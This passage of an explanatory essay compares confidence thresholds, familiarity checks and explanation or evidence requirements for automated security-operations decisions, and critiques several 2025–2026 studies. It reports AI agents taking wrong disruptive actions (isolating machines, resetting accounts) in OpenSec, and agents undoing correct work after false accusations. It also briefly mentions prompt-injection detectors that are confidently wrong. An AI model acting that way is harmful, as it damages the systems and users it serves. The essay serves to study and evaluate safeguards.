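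A raw score often isn't a probability. If only 9 in 100 alerts that score 0.97 are real, the probability that the workstation alert is real is 0.09. Calibration replaces the score with the share of past cases at that score that were attacks. The SOC can then compare that share with C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_saved). If the calibration holds, this rule follows the cost formula exactly, without requiring an explanation of the alert.

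But calibration doesn't help the SOC choose better cases. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant. For a yes-or-no verdict, this leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so the top 189 alerts stay the same. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling made a model's confidence on images much more accurate but didn't bring its choice of cases any closer to the ideal.

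Choosing which cases a model should answer is called selective classification. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states the aim precisely, as finding a confidence threshold θ such that

P(verdict is wrong | confidence > θ) ≤ α

For an automated action with a threshold of 0.8, α would be 0.2. The paper proves a bound of this kind for a particular algorithm. Such guarantees generally require new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to change that distribution.

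*VX-One* (2026) tested a model on families of network attack that were missing from its training data. On one dataset, UNSW, the model abstained in 37.5% of cases and named the wrong attack in 55.0% when the threshold was 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the wrong answers to 0.66%, but the model then abstained in 97.3% of cases, so a SOC would have got almost no automation from it. On other data, the model rarely abstained at a fixed threshold and mostly classified the new attacks as harmless traffic. *VX-One* concludes that no threshold transfers from one dataset to another.

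A detector can be most confident when it is wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. It predicts, but hasn't tested, that sending low-confidence inputs to a person will help "least exactly where it is needed most", because the detector's confidence isn't low on the missed attacks that matter.

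Another family of methods asks whether a case resembles anything the detector has seen. Transcend, a system from 2017, does this for malware. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, presented a successor called Transcendent, which appeared at a conference in 2022. It works as follows:

1. The classifier gives its verdict, for example "malicious".
2. Transcendent measures how unusual the case is compared with past cases of that class. For some classifiers, this is how close the case lies to the boundary between the classes.
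3. It computes a p-value, the share of those past cases that are at least as unusual. If 4 out of 1,000 are, the p-value is 0.004.
4. If the p-value is below a threshold for that class, Transcendent rejects the verdict and leaves the case for an expert or another tool.

Barbero and colleagues trained a detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, its F1 score averaged 0.440 to 0.483, depending on how they split the training data. On the verdicts that Transcendent kept, it averaged 0.762 in the version that needs the least computation and 0.950 in the best version. Rejecting verdicts with a plain threshold on the classifier's probability did far worse. It raised the average only from 0.455 to 0.532 in the best version, and lowered it from 0.405 to 0.388 in the version that needs the least computation.

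Transcendent rejected an average of about 26 apps a day, and the rejection rate rose each year as malware changed. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can examine 80 samples a day. They also found that the 2017 evaluation had been too easy, because it combined two datasets that differed more than malware normally changes from one year to the next. On PDF files, which changed little over time, a plain probability threshold worked much better than it had on Android apps, but Transcendent still outperformed it.

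These results are impressive, but they mostly concern missed attacks. In two of the three versions, every malicious app that Transcendent rejected would have evaded the classifier. The F1 score combines misses with false alarms, so it doesn't show how many harmless apps would have avoided being blocked. Transcendent would also accept the workstation alert, because a large transfer to a new destination at 02:00 looks like the thefts in the training data. Confidence and familiarity can't distinguish a harmless case from an attack with the same features. A requirement to check the backup schedule can, which is the best reason to think it could outperform the alternatives.

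### What existing studies have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared an explanation requirement for security actions with a confidence threshold that lets through the same number of cases. Several studies are closely related, in different ways.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) introduces REX, a program that withholds a prediction if its explanation is poor. REX learns to recognize poor explanations from faithfulness and stability scores and from human ratings. The paper compares REX with methods that reject low-confidence predictions and methods that reject unfamiliar cases. This is close to the experiment needed to test an explanation requirement, but it measured how well each method found bad explanations rather than wrong predictions, and none of the data came from security.

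In Stradiotti and colleagues' largest test with people, participants rated explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will become a goal. REX ranked a good explanation above a bad one 64% of the time. Ranking by the model's confidence did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On one medical dataset, the figure for confidence was only 24%, so the model tended to be more confident when its explanation was worse. Explanation quality is clearly different from confidence. In a SOC, an explanation requirement might therefore catch errors that a confidence threshold misses, or it might reject correct verdicts because somebody disliked the explanation. Stradiotti and colleagues say that REX isn't meant to make the accepted predictions more accurate.

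*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDA, a system that imposes evidence requirements on decisions about security alerts. One language-model agent investigates an alert and proposes a verdict, a second checks the verdict for flaws, and a third, the Judge, decides. The Judge may escalate an alert to an analyst only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss an alert, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete search.

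One alert shows how such a rule can prevent a mistaken action. An account had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes, and the first agent classified this as an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The second agent pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and that the record contained no failed login and no outside address. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert, whereas a system using a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have acted on it. In all, the Judge overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of which were false accusations.

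AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, while five simpler ways of using the same language model missed between 40.4% and 70.2%. Tsegai and colleagues didn't include a confidence threshold in the comparison. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and none of the 1,022 benign alerts did. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, whereas AIDA caught 96.9% with about 12. Choosing that filter would have required knowing which alerts were attacks, and it might be useless against other attacks. AIDA also did well on a second scenario with different attacks, missing one of about 20. Still, we can learn little about the value of evidence requirements from a test set that two detection rules nearly solve.

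The study includes a partial test of the Judge. On 300 alerts, removing the Judge raised false alarms from one to nine. But this also gave the final decision to the agent whose job was to find flaws, so the evidence requirements may not explain the whole difference.

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, measured whether agents check evidence without being required to. Four language models each handled 40 simulated incidents and could isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Depending on the model, they took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, although whenever they acted they also identified the real threat. They fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% to 54.2% of their actions. DeepSeek 3.2 checked most often but took at least one wrong action in 65% of incidents, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which checked less often. Four models are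 too few to establish a pattern, but this is a reason not to assume that a check before each action makes the action right. Barnes didn't test a requirement directly, which would have meant blocking the unchecked actions.

Outside security operations, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that undo correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A written instruction to find new, checkable evidence before deleting or reversing anything cut the severity of false confessions by about 57%. Two measures of the resulting damage fell most, by about 74%, when software blocked destructive commands at suspicious moments until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. For a SOC, this suggests enforcing an explanation requirement in the software that carries out the action as well as in the agent's instructions. The experiment did not compare either method with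 a confidence threshold.

### A claimed 34% fall in disruptions

*Human-in-the-Loop Explainable AI for Reliable Autonomous Cybersecurity Infrastructure* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that combining human review with explanations reduced disruptions from false positives by 34%. The paper is a preprint, and its server marks it as not peer-reviewed.

Adebayo ran a prototype for six months on about 50 virtual machines, with five analysts and a series of simulated attacks. The system sent a case to an analyst under rules such as "confidence below 85% and high divergence in the SHAP values". Unnecessary blocks and isolations fell to 5.7 per 1,000 alerts, from 8.7 in a fully automated run the previous month. The system made 92% of decisions without a person, down from 100%.

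The paper doesn't report the number of alerts or a margin of error. With 2,000 alerts in each period, there would be about 17 wrong actions in one and 11 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000, there would be 870 and 570, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The two periods also differed in ways unrelated to the explanations. One lasted a month and the other six, the simulated attacks changed, and the model was retrained on analysts' corrections during the study.

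Even if the fall is real, the study can't show that explanations caused it. The trigger combines low confidence with unstable explanations, so low confidence alone may have caused the fall. Analysts may also have caught the errors by looking at the logs. Adebayo's stated purpose includes a comparison with human review without explanations, but the results don't include one. They also leave out missed attacks and the time that cases spent waiting for an analyst.

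Sending a random 8% of decisions to the analysts would have prevented about 0.7 wrong actions per 1,000 alerts on average, even if they caught every error they saw. The reported fall was 3.0 per 1,000, so either the trigger selected cases well or something else improved. Adebayo could have distinguished between these possibilities by sending the least confident 8% of decisions to the same five analysts, without explanations, and counting the remaining wrong actions.
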